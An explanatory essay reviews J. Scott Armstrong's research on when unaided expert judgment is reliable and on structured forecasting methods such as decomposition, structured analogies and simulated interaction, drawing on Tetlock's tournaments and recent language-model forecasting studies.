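# J. Scott Armstrong on unaided expert judgment and structured forecasting methods

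## When an expert's own judgment is a sound basis for a forecast

J. Scott Armstrong (1937–2023) was a professor of marketing at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and a leading researcher on forecasting methods. He helped found the *Journal of Forecasting* and the *International Journal of Forecasting*. He also edited *Principles of Forecasting* (2001), a handbook for which 39 researchers and 123 expert reviewers assessed the experimental evidence. It contains 139 principles, each of which describes how to forecast under a given condition.

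People usually get a forecast by asking someone who knows the subject. Armstrong called this unaided judgment, meaning that the person forecasts by thinking about the question, without a prescribed procedure. For more than forty years, he argued that unaided judgment is a poor guide in complex, uncertain situations, and that structured methods, which use fixed steps to draw out and apply what people know, do better. But structured methods take time, and Armstrong did not think every forecast needs one, so anyone making or judging a forecast first has to decide whether an expert's own judgment is good enough.

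### The seer-sucker claim

Armstrong (1980) argued in *The Seer-Sucker Theory* that "suckers will pay for the existence of seers," however strong the evidence against people who sell predictions. He claimed that in forecasting change, accuracy rises with domain expertise (knowledge of and experience in the subject) only up to a low threshold, which a person can reach quickly and easily. Beyond that threshold, more expertise adds little accuracy and may even reduce it. Armstrong did think experts were useful for assessing the present situation. For forecasting change, he advised hiring several of the cheapest experts available, preferably ones with no stake in the outcome.

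Much of Armstrong's evidence came from finance. Alfred Cowles examined 255 editorials by Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for successful forecasting, and found 90 forecasts of a change in the stock market between 1902 and 1929. Half of them were correct. An experiment by Austin Grigg shows more clearly the threshold above which more expertise did not improve predictions. Psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients, then predicted how each client would fill out three personality tests. The psychologists did no better than the trainees, but both groups did significantly better than the undergraduates.

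Armstrong also reported studies that favored the experts. George Wise checked 1,556 predictions published in the United States between 1890 and 1940 and found that people with experience in the relevant field did slightly better than outsiders. In a study of football score predictions, bookmakers did a little better than sportswriters, who did a little better than graduate students and faculty. Armstrong argued that gains this small show up only in large samples, so they give a client no practical reason to believe any single expert.

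The evidence is more uneven than the article's tone suggests. The stock market is an unusually hard test because prices already reflect much of what informed people know, so Hamilton's record is little evidence about experts in other fields. Grigg's psychologists judged what their clients were like at the time rather than forecasting change, which is close to the task Armstrong considered suitable for experts. Armstrong allowed that the theory might not hold in every field, but asked experts to carry the burden of proof. In *Research on Forecasting*, Armstrong (1986) repeated the finding about forecasts of change but admitted that direct evidence of experts' skill at assessing the present was sparse.

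The "sucker" half of the theory has some experimental support. In *Demand Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2012) describe an experiment in which people could buy sealed predictions of the next toss of a fair coin. The more often earlier predictions had come true, the more people would pay for the next one.

In 1980 Armstrong argued that greater knowledge does not help because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing further sequences. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most people guessed a narrower rule, such as adding two each time, and proposed only sequences that fitted it. About a quarter found the rule. When Wason told the others that they were wrong and let them continue, about half kept seeking support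 for the rule he had just rejected.

Armstrong thought that people become more likely to reject evidence against their views as they feel more expert. He cited a study by George Strickler in which highly expert subjects rejected valid evidence against their views, while less expert subjects used it and became more accurate. He recommended writing down several competing hypotheses at the start, so that evidence against one can count in favor of another. The 1980 article does not discuss feedback, which became important in his later account.

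### A test for trusting unaided judgment

Armstrong eventually attached conditions to the general claim. In *Forecasting Methods and Principles* (2017), he and Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher at the University of South Australia, listed three circumstances in which expertise alone has no apparent value for accuracy: situations with three or more important causal factors, where people understand cause and effect poorly, and where experts do not get frequent, well-summarized feedback on their predictions.

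To decide whether to rely on an expert's forecast, a reader can ask how many causes matter to the outcome, whether anyone knows from evidence how those causes work, and how often the expert has made this kind of forecast and then found out clearly whether it was right. A shop manager who orders bread every evening, and sees the next evening how much is left, can answer all three questions well for that forecast, but not for a forecast of the sales of a new chain of shops abroad.

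Green and Armstrong accepted that unaided judgment can be useful when experts make many forecasts about similar situations they understand, and get good feedback on those forecasts. Experience also supplies simple rules of thumb. Armstrong and Green gave the example of US Airways Flight 1549, whose pilot landed on the Hudson River after losing engine power. He used the gaze heuristic, a rule that an aircraft will not reach a landing point that keeps rising in the windshield.

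Armstrong and Green join their conditions with "and" and don't say whether to trust an expert when a situation meets only some of them. A weather forecaster, for example, has to deal with far more than three causes but learns the next day whether it rained. In such cases the expert's record is the best guide, because it shows accuracy directly, while the number of causes is only indirect evidence. An even easier check is to ask the same expert the same question twice, since two very different answers cannot both be accurate. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen did this with seven software professionals, who estimated the work needed for six projects and then estimated it again a month or more later. The median difference between the two answers was 50 percent.

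Unaided judgment also fails on problems of exponential growth, even when the cause is simple. Armstrong asked 20 business students how thick a sheet of paper would be after 40 folds. Thirteen said less than a foot, and nobody said more than 2,000 miles. Each fold doubles the thickness, so a sheet a tenth of a millimeter thick would reach 0.1 × 2⁴⁰ millimeters, or about 110,000 kilometers. (Armstrong gave the answer as the distance to the moon, which would take two more folds with paper of that thickness.) The students had all the information they needed to find the answer with a calculator, but the 13 who said less than a foot were too low by a factor of more than 300 million.

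### Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest test of Armstrong's claim. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next, and began to wonder what the word "expert" meant. Over 20 years, he gathered more than 82,000 short- and long-term forecasts from 284 experts on matters such as economic growth and spending on health and education in different countries. He published the results in 2005. According to Green and Armstrong, the experts were little more accurate than non-experts and less accurate than simple models.

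This is much better evidence than Hamilton's editorials because it covers many experts, many questions, and real forecasts of change. It also fits the conditions that Armstrong later set out, because economic growth has many causes, economists dispute how they work, and a long-range forecaster may wait years to learn the result. It is weak evidence about experts who work under better conditions.

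Tetlock's next large project, the Good Judgment Project, gave a more hopeful result. He and Barbara Mellers launched it in 2011 as one of five academic teams in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the tournament ran until 2015 and drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Forecasters gave probabilities, and the organizers graded them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so a perfect score is 0. Someone who gives an event a 60 percent chance scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32 if it happens and 0.72 if it does not.

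After the first year, the project put its top 2 percent of forecasters into separate teams and called them superforecasters. These teams significantly outperformed every other group, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that they kept up their accuracy for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, instead of falling back toward the average as people who top a ranking by luck tend to do.

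That contradicts part of the 1980 article. Armstrong had listed previous success among the measures of expertise that, above a low level, are unrelated to accuracy, but in the tournament it predicted accuracy well. Some people do have a modest skill at forecasting. However, the project had mostly recruited talented amateurs, so its results don't support hiring specialists. They suggest that forecasting skill is separate from knowledge of a subject. One of the studies in Armstrong's own article also suggests this. Twelve health care professionals predicted how long 379 mental patients would stay in hospital. Their scores ranged from 63 to 86 percent correct, so some were apparently much better at the task than others, but those with more experience in psychology were no more accurate.

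The superforecasters did not work unaided either. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions to test the effects of training, teamwork and grouping the best performers together. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), greater accuracy was associated with training in probabilistic reasoning, belonging to a team that discussed its reasons, spending longer on a question and updating often. The questions covered only the next few weeks to several months (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021), so participants repeatedly learned how they had done. Armstrong, who served on the project's advisory board, expected judgment to work under conditions close to these.

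*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* lists political knowledge among the predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness. This finding is more awkward for Armstrong. A defender could fairly answer that amateurs differ in knowledge near his threshold, where he expected knowledge to help. But that answer makes his claim hard to test, because he never defined the threshold in measurable terms.

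Popular accounts of the project often add that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30 percent. The figure compares the project's pooled forecasts, which included those of thousands of ordinary participants, with prices on the analysts' internal prediction market. The two sides combined opinions differently, which may account for some or all of the gap. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022), a review of the research, found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but no robust evidence that they beat domain experts.

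### Experts and generalists on the same questions

A direct comparison of domain experts and superforecasters became available in 2025. It came from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity, which had 169 participants from the two groups and is described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022 and that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025.

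Overall, neither side was clearly more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which is small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

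The pattern resembles Armstrong's curve, with a large gain in accuracy from the public to informed people and none from generalists to specialists. But it does not prove him right, because the superforecasters were chosen for their proven skill, and the experts may have made up for less skill with more knowledge. If so, the two groups would tie even though domain expertise improved accuracy.

The experts were more accurate on AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four questions. The first three concern scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge across many academic subjects (MMLU) and reading long passages (QuALITY).

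| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts thus gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability, although they too thought them unlikely. On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also expected nearly twice as much capture of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups expected far too much. In both subjects the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts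 more accurate only where progress was fast. With so few questions, it is hard to tell whether the experts did better there because of knowledge or because of optimism about their own field.

Other comparisons of AI forecasts also favor people who know the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts also underestimated progress over the following period, but by less than superforecasters did.

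The experts' lead is no reason to trust their unaided judgment. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd blames some of his own errors on misreading steady growth on a logarithmic scale, the mistake Armstrong's students made with the folded paper.

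### The dispute over climate and polar bears

Armstrong's most controversial use of the claim was against climate science. In 2007 he and Green published an audit of the temperature forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They compared the procedures behind the forecasts with the principles in the handbook. They had enough information to rate the procedures on 89 principles and judged that 72 were violated. They concluded that the forecasts amounted to scientists' opinions in mathematical form, and that the research on expert judgment was therefore a reason to doubt the forecasts. Armstrong also complained that none of 17 articles by climatologists referred to the literature on forecasting methods.

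He then testified before Congress that forecasts of polar bear numbers were too flawed to justify listing the bear as an endangered species. In June 2007 he challenged Al Gore to a bet of $10,000 each on global temperatures. Gore declined, saying he did not gamble, and the climatologist Gavin Schmidt called the proposal essentially a bet on year-to-year noise in the weather.

Climate scientists and biologists rejected the audits. Kevin Trenberth, a climatologist, replied that the IPCC reports address many of the points Armstrong had accused them of neglecting. Steven Amstrup and colleagues, whose polar bear research Armstrong had criticized, published a rebuttal in 2009 that concluded every claim against them was mistaken or misleading. They also argued that the principles, which came from business forecasting, were "too ambiguous and subjective" to serve as a basis for auditing scientific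 work.

Armstrong's own writings count against his view that a projection from a model is unaided judgment. Green and Armstrong list unaided judgment and causal models as separate methods, and Armstrong wrote in 1986 that causal methods are effective for long-range forecasting and that forecasters should build them on prior theory. A climate model calculates its results from physical laws, and other scientists can run it again and compare the output with measurements, which they can't do with a hunch. Scientists do use judgment to decide which processes to include and how to represent them, and biologists probably rely on it more when they estimate how a loss of sea ice will affect the number of bears. But Armstrong and Green themselves say that quantitative methods typically require judgmental inputs, and they still recommend such methods.

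The evidence on stock market editors and political experts therefore does not apply to climate models. Armstrong also warned against complex methods that nobody has validated, and that objection might apply. It depends on how well a given model's earlier projections match later observations, which cannot be determined by counting references to the forecasting literature.

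## Breaking a question into parts

Decomposition is the easiest structured method to try when an expert's own judgment is not good enough, because one person can do it in a few minutes. The forecaster estimates the parts of a quantity separately and calculates the whole from them, usually by multiplication. For example, a firm can forecast its brand's sales by forecasting the size of the market and the brand's share of it, then multiplying the two. Armstrong's first experiment with decomposition suggested that it rarely does harm, but his later work found that it can make some estimates much worse.

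### How to split a question

The forecaster should first check that the whole is hard to estimate, since decomposition adds little when people already know the number. To choose the parts, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, followed four rules. They used as many relevant parts as people could handle in the time available, made the parts roughly equal in importance, chose parts that people knew fairly well, and made sure that simple arithmetic would give the answer. The forecaster then estimates each part and calculates the answer from those estimates.

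One question in the experiment was how many packs of Polaroid color film people used in the United States in 1970. Few people have any idea of the total, but most know something about families and cameras. The table breaks the question into the same parts as the experiment did, but the estimates are invented.

| Part | Estimate | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| US population | 200 million | 200 million people |
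| People per family | 4 | 50 million families |
| Families that own a camera | 80% | 40 million families |
| Camera-owning families with a Polaroid | 25% | 10 million families |
| Packs of film per Polaroid owner in a year | 6 | 60 million packs |
| Share of the film that is color | 70% | 42 million packs |

The true answer was 51 million packs. The error ratio is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller, so a perfect estimate has a ratio of 1. Here it is 51/42, or about 1.2. A mistake in any part carries through to the total, so someone who guessed 12 packs per owner instead of 6 would get 84 million, with an error ratio of about 1.6.

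### The 1975 experiment

Armstrong and his coauthors gave questions of this kind to 151 students at the Wharton School. They randomly divided each class, asking half the students for the total and the other half for the parts. Two groups each answered five questions and a third answered three, for 13 comparisons. Decomposition was significantly more accurate in nine and worse in only one, where the median error ratio rose from 5.9 to 6.0.

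Decomposition helped more when the question was harder. Students could estimate the number of American families (57 million) quite well without it. In one group the median error ratio was 1.3 with either method, and in another it fell from 1.4 to 1.2. US tobacco production (1.8 billion pounds) was much harder to estimate, and decomposition reduced the ratio from 103.2 to 2.1 in one group, from 18.0 to 7.4 in another and from 9.0 to 5.7 in the third. Across the three groups, 64 percent of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of the decomposed ones. The direct answers varied so much between groups of about 25 students that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

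Decomposition can greatly improve an estimate and still leave it useless. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent to a radio contest (the answer was 66.5 million). Decomposition cut the median error ratio from 831.3 to 147.8 in one group and from 351.0 to 184.7 in the other.

The researchers also gave the students an advantage by choosing the parts for them. A forecaster at work usually has to choose the parts as well as estimate them. In a small side test, 11 students who split the questions themselves did worse on both questions tested than 11 who received ready-made parts, though the differences were not statistically significant.

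### When splitting makes an estimate worse

Armstrong and Donald MacGregor of Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, later looked for the limits of the method. They suspected that decomposition helps mainly by sparing people from guessing very large numbers, which few can picture. Armstrong's own 1975 article was an embarrassing example. It had misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and other papers had repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

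In *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), 280 people recruited through newspaper advertisements estimated ten quantities. Six of the quantities were above 3.5 million, and four were about 4,000 or less. The table gives the average (geometric mean) error ratios.

| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
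| World wheat production, bushels per year | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.54 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
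| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |

Decomposition improved five of the six estimates of large quantities, although the small gains for shoes and pants could be due to chance. It worsened three of the four estimates of small quantities, but only the result for Argentine immigrants was statistically clear. The error ratio of 1.86 for auto accidents is probably too low. A quarter of the decomposed answers were below about 1.2 million and a quarter were above about 63 million, which implies an average error ratio of at least 2.7. That would still be a very large improvement on 93.33.

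Decomposition can fail because errors multiply along with the estimates. MacGregor and Armstrong gave the example of two parts that are each 20 percent too high. Their product is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the true value, which is 44 percent too high. If one part is 20 percent too high and the other 20 percent too low, the product is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times the true value, an error of only 4 percent. Decomposition therefore works best when the errors in the parts are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions.

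More parts also mean more errors to multiply. Suppose each part is typically wrong by a factor of two. With two parts, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7 if the errors are independent (2 raised to the power √2) and by a factor of 4 if both are in the same direction. With six parts, the factors are about 5.5 and 64. Splitting a question into six such parts would help someone whose direct guess is likely to be wrong by a factor of 100, but probably not someone whose guess is likely to be within a factor of five.

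The immigration question went wrong in this way. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate. The middle half of the direct answers ranged from about 2,000 to 20,000. With decomposition, the middle half ranged from about 4,000 to 550,000, so at least three-quarters of the answers were too high and the errors could not cancel. One part was the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of about two. In practice they could have looked it up, but that error explains only a little of the nearly tenfold loss of accuracy.

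Such one-sided errors could come from a tendency found in small language models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. If people do the same, they will overestimate the tiny share of a population that immigrated from Argentina, and multiplying that share by the correct population will give far too many immigrants. Averaging several people's estimates would not remove the error, because they would all make it.

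### From known facts to forecasts

In their 2017 checklist paper, Armstrong and Green reported that decomposition reduced error by 42 percent relative to the comparison method. They took the figure from MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, which summarized three studies, including the 1975 experiment. This average is a poor guide to any particular question. In the 1994 experiment, decomposition lowered the error ratio by 98 percent for auto accidents but raised it nearly tenfold for Argentine immigrants. Armstrong and Green do not mention where they give the figure that decomposition can do harm. MacGregor is more careful and recommends the method only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

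A more basic objection is that almanac questions are not forecasts. The answers already existed, and people only had to make good use of what they half remembered. Someone forecasting film sales five years ahead also has to predict how camera ownership and film use will change, and Armstrong thought that people were poor at predicting change. So the experiments show that decomposition can help people estimate the present, which is often where a forecast starts, but not that it helps them predict change. The 1975 article does cite one study of real predictions, Einhorn (1972), which found that decomposition improved predictions of how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live.

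Armstrong's best answer to the objection came from work on time series, which are records of a quantity over successive years. Total road deaths, for instance, equal miles driven multiplied by the death rate per mile. Miles driven tend to grow, while better roads and safer cars bring the death rate down. The trend in total deaths depends on which is changing faster, so it can reverse even when neither part changes direction. It therefore makes sense to project the two parts separately and multiply the results.

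Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005) tested this in *Decomposition by Causal Forces* on 12 annual series about road and airline accidents, computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production. They made 800 forecasts, from one to ten years ahead. They expected the method to work when the forecaster knows enough to separate the opposing causes and can forecast each part fairly accurately. A forecaster can check how accurate the forecasts of the parts are by holding back some years of data and predicting them from earlier years.

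According to Armstrong and Green, decomposition cut errors by two-thirds for the five series that clearly met the conditions and by half for the four that partly met them. It made little difference for the other three. These were true forecasts, which makes them better evidence than almanac questions, but they covered only a few subjects. The study also used statistical extrapolation where an ordinary forecast would use a person's judgment, so it does not show that people can predict the parts.

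### Recent tests with language models

Researchers have recently tried splitting real forecasting questions with language models, which can answer hundreds of questions under controlled conditions. Most of these questions ask whether an event will happen, so the answer is a probability. The studies below use a version of the Brier score that counts only one of the two squared gaps, so scores are half as large as on the scale described earlier. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

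Simply telling a model to break a question into parts has not helped. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 questions, using four models released in 2024. A prompt to split the event into parts worsened the score by 0.007, and a prompt to make a rough calculation from parts worsened it by 0.008. A prompt to split up the time period improved it by 0.008. None of these differences was significant. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from an initial probability and revising it for each piece of evidence, significantly worsened the score, by 0.030.

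Splitting a question did better when it led to more research. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a model write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions, then research and forecast each one. Another model read this material before making the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4 percent of random resamples of the questions, just short of the usual 95 percent standard. The sub-questions brought extra research, some of it done two days later, so the gain may have come from better information rather than from the splitting.

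Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to Armstrong's procedure in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, because arithmetic produced the final answer. Their system calculates a starting probability, using a quantitative model where suitable, and converts it to odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not). It then multiplies the odds by a separate number for each relevant factor that the starting probability leaves out. A starting probability of 30 percent gives odds of 0.43. News that doubles the odds raises them to 0.86, or a probability of 46 percent. Counting the same news twice under different names would raise the probability to 63 percent, so the system merges or drops factors that share a cause.

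On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.123 with the system, compared with 0.134 when it searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose (lower is better). On another market, Kalshi, the scores were 0.087 and 0.103. The system also changed what the model searched for, which could account for part of the gain. But adding the separate factors improved on the starting probability alone for all three models tested.

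Choosing the right parts in advance may be harder than it looks. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the sub-questions on which their forecasts would disagree, then compared these with the actual disagreements among many forecasts. The two lists overlapped less than they would have after a random shuffle. On whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model named the airline's cash as the issue, but its forecasts differed over how much weight to give a rival's recent bankruptcy. The study did not measure whether better sub-questions make forecasts more accurate, but it suggests making a few quick forecasts first and splitting the question according to where they differ.

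### A rule for deciding when to decompose

MacGregor and Armstrong proposed a test for deciding whether to break an important estimate into parts. If people say they know little about the quantity, the forecaster asks roughly 20 of them to estimate it directly. If the highest quarter of their answers averages a million or more, the forecaster considers breaking the estimate into parts, but does so only if people agree more closely on the parts and the calculated total than on the direct estimate.

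Someone working alone can make a similar check by guessing a low and a high figure for the whole and for each part. Suppose a forecaster answers the Polaroid question directly with a range of 5 million to 500 million packs, so the high figure is 100 times the low one. The guesses for the parts might be 3 to 4 people per family, 60 to 90 percent of families with a camera, 15 to 40 percent of those with a Polaroid, 3 to 12 packs each and 50 to 90 percent color. After looking up the population, the forecaster can calculate a total of between about 7 million and 260 million packs. Even if every error goes the same way, the high total is only 38 times the low one, so the split is worthwhile.

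The ranges should be wide, because people are usually too sure of their estimates. In the 1994 experiment, people making direct estimates expected 38.9 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 10.9 percent were. Those using decomposition were almost as overconfident. If the range from the parts is wider than the direct one, the forecaster should look up more of the parts or try another split. If that doesn't narrow the range enough, the forecaster should keep the direct estimate. For a future quantity, the ranges must also allow for how each part could change by the date being forecast.

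## Forecasting from similar past cases

Decomposition suits forecasts of quantities, but many forecasts are about what people will decide, such as whether a union will strike or a board will accept a takeover bid. People often answer these questions by recalling an earlier case. Armstrong and Green turned this habit into a procedure called structured analogies. In a test on eight real conflicts, experts who used it were right more often than experts who relied on unaided judgment. The gain was about half the figure Armstrong and Green later gave.

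### How to use structured analogies

As Armstrong and Green describe the method, an administrator writes a description of the situation and lists the decisions that could end it. About ten experts, working separately, then name similar past cases, rate how similar each is to the present one, and match each outcome to one of the listed decisions. The administrator takes the decision implied by the case each expert rated most similar, and uses the most common of these decisions as the forecast.

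Suppose a city council plans to close a public swimming pool, and residents have occupied the building. The council could close the pool anyway (A), keep it open for shorter hours (B), or let the residents run it (C). Here are made-up answers from one expert, who rates each past case's similarity to this one from 0 to 10.

| Past case | Similarity | What happened | Matching decision |
|---|---|---|---|
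| Readers occupied a library | 8 | The city cut its opening hours | B |
| Parents held a sit-in at a school | 5 | The city closed the school | A |
| Residents petitioned to save a museum | 3 | A local group took it over | C |

The library is the closest case, so this expert's answer counts as B. If the ten experts' closest cases give five answers of B, three of A and two of C, the forecast is B, that the council will keep the pool open for shorter hours.

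A councilor who wanted to close the pool could cite the school, and a campaigner could cite the museum. Armstrong and Green warn against confusing their method with this common use of analogies to justify a decision someone already prefers. Their procedure makes it harder to pick a convenient precedent, because experts have to rate every case they list and the administrator works out the forecast. Experts could still rate a case highly because they like how it ended, so the administrator could ask someone else to rate the cases from descriptions without the outcomes.

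### The experiment on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, measured how well experts forecast without such a method. They used eight real conflicts that were obscure or disguised so that few people would recognize them. They emailed descriptions of the conflicts to specialists in the subject of each conflict, in conflict management and in forecasting, and paid university students to read the same material in lecture halls. Everyone chose from a list of three to six possible decisions.

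The experts were right in 32 percent of their 106 forecasts and the students in 29 percent of their 169, averaged across the conflicts. Random picks would have been right 28 percent of the time, and the difference between the experts and chance was not statistically significant. Before giving talks on forecasting, Green and Armstrong had asked their audiences how accurate such forecasts would be. The typical guess was 45 percent for experts and 30 percent for students.

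The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict. The last two columns come from Green (2005), *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. Game theorists use mathematics to study how people choose when the result depends on what others choose. In simulated interaction, people play the parties to the conflict, and the decision they reach is the forecast.

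| Conflict | Chance | Students | Experts | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| Appliance maker seeks to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 5 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| Managers argue over a costly investment | 33 | 29 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
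| Employee resists the downgrading of her job | 25 | 44 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over river water | 33 | 45 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 68 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 29 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

The experts' accuracy ranged from 0 percent on the takeover to 73 percent on the nurses' strike. Students also found the strike easy to forecast and the takeover hard, so accuracy depended much more on the conflict than on who made the forecast.

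Experts with more experience were not more accurate. Those with less than five years in conflict management were right 36 percent of the time, and those with more were right 29 percent of the time. Forecasts made with more confidence were not more accurate either. Green and Armstrong measured confidence by asking the experts how likely they would have been to change their forecasts if they had spent longer on them. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a press release from the society that published the study, 28 percent of the 68 high-confidence forecasts were correct, compared with 41 percent of the 35 low-confidence ones.

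Green and Armstrong also tried changing the wording of the question, asking some students to imagine 100 situations like the one described and say how many would end in each decision. These students were right 33 percent of the time, the same as students who just picked the most likely decision, although psychologists had suggested that people judge better when they think about a class of cases instead of a single one. The students could answer without recalling any actual cases, and as students they may have known few.

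### How much the analogies helped

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) found that experts who used the full procedure did better, with 46 percent of their forecasts for the same eight conflicts correct. The figure rose to 60 percent among experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts who worked together were no more accurate than those who worked alone.

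In their 2017 checklist paper, Armstrong and Green put the gain at a 41 percent reduction in errors. The overall results give a reduction of only 21 percent, since unaided experts were wrong 68 percent of the time and users of structured analogies 54 percent of the time ((68 − 54)/68). The 41 percent figure matches the result for the selected experts, who were wrong 40 percent of the time ((68 − 40)/68). The press release had given a similar figure, 39 percent, but only for experts who could think of at least two analogies. Armstrong and Green did not mention any such condition in 2017.

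The selected group was small. Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a doctoral thesis on the same research, reports that 41 experts working alone made 60 forecasts with structured analogies, and only some of those would have met both conditions. If half did, 60 percent correct would mean 18 out of 30, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Even the overall gain is uncertain. The comparison is between 60 forecasts based on similar past cases and 96 that experts made alone with unaided judgment. If the two methods were equally accurate, samples of this size would show a gap of 14 percentage points or more about 8 percent of the time.

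The selected experts may also have had easier conflicts to forecast. More specialists have probably dealt with a nurses' pay dispute, which unaided experts usually got right, than with artists who want the government to buy their unsold paintings. But experience did not make unaided experts more accurate, so the selected group's success may show that experience helps once experts have a method for using it. That would fit Armstrong's view of expertise, but to test it, researchers would have to give equally experienced experts the same conflicts and randomly assign half of them to use analogies.

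The 46 percent figure probably understates the method's accuracy, because it counts each expert's forecast separately, while the recommended procedure takes the most common answer from about ten experts. If each expert is more likely to choose the right decision than any other, the most common answer will usually be right more often than a single expert.

### Acting out the conflict

Simulated interaction was the most accurate method tried on these conflicts, and it did not need experts. The forecaster describes each party's role, writes a short account of the situation and lists the possible decisions. Participants each take one role and negotiate or argue in character until they reach a decision, usually within an hour. The forecaster repeats the simulation with new groups and uses the most common decision as the forecast.

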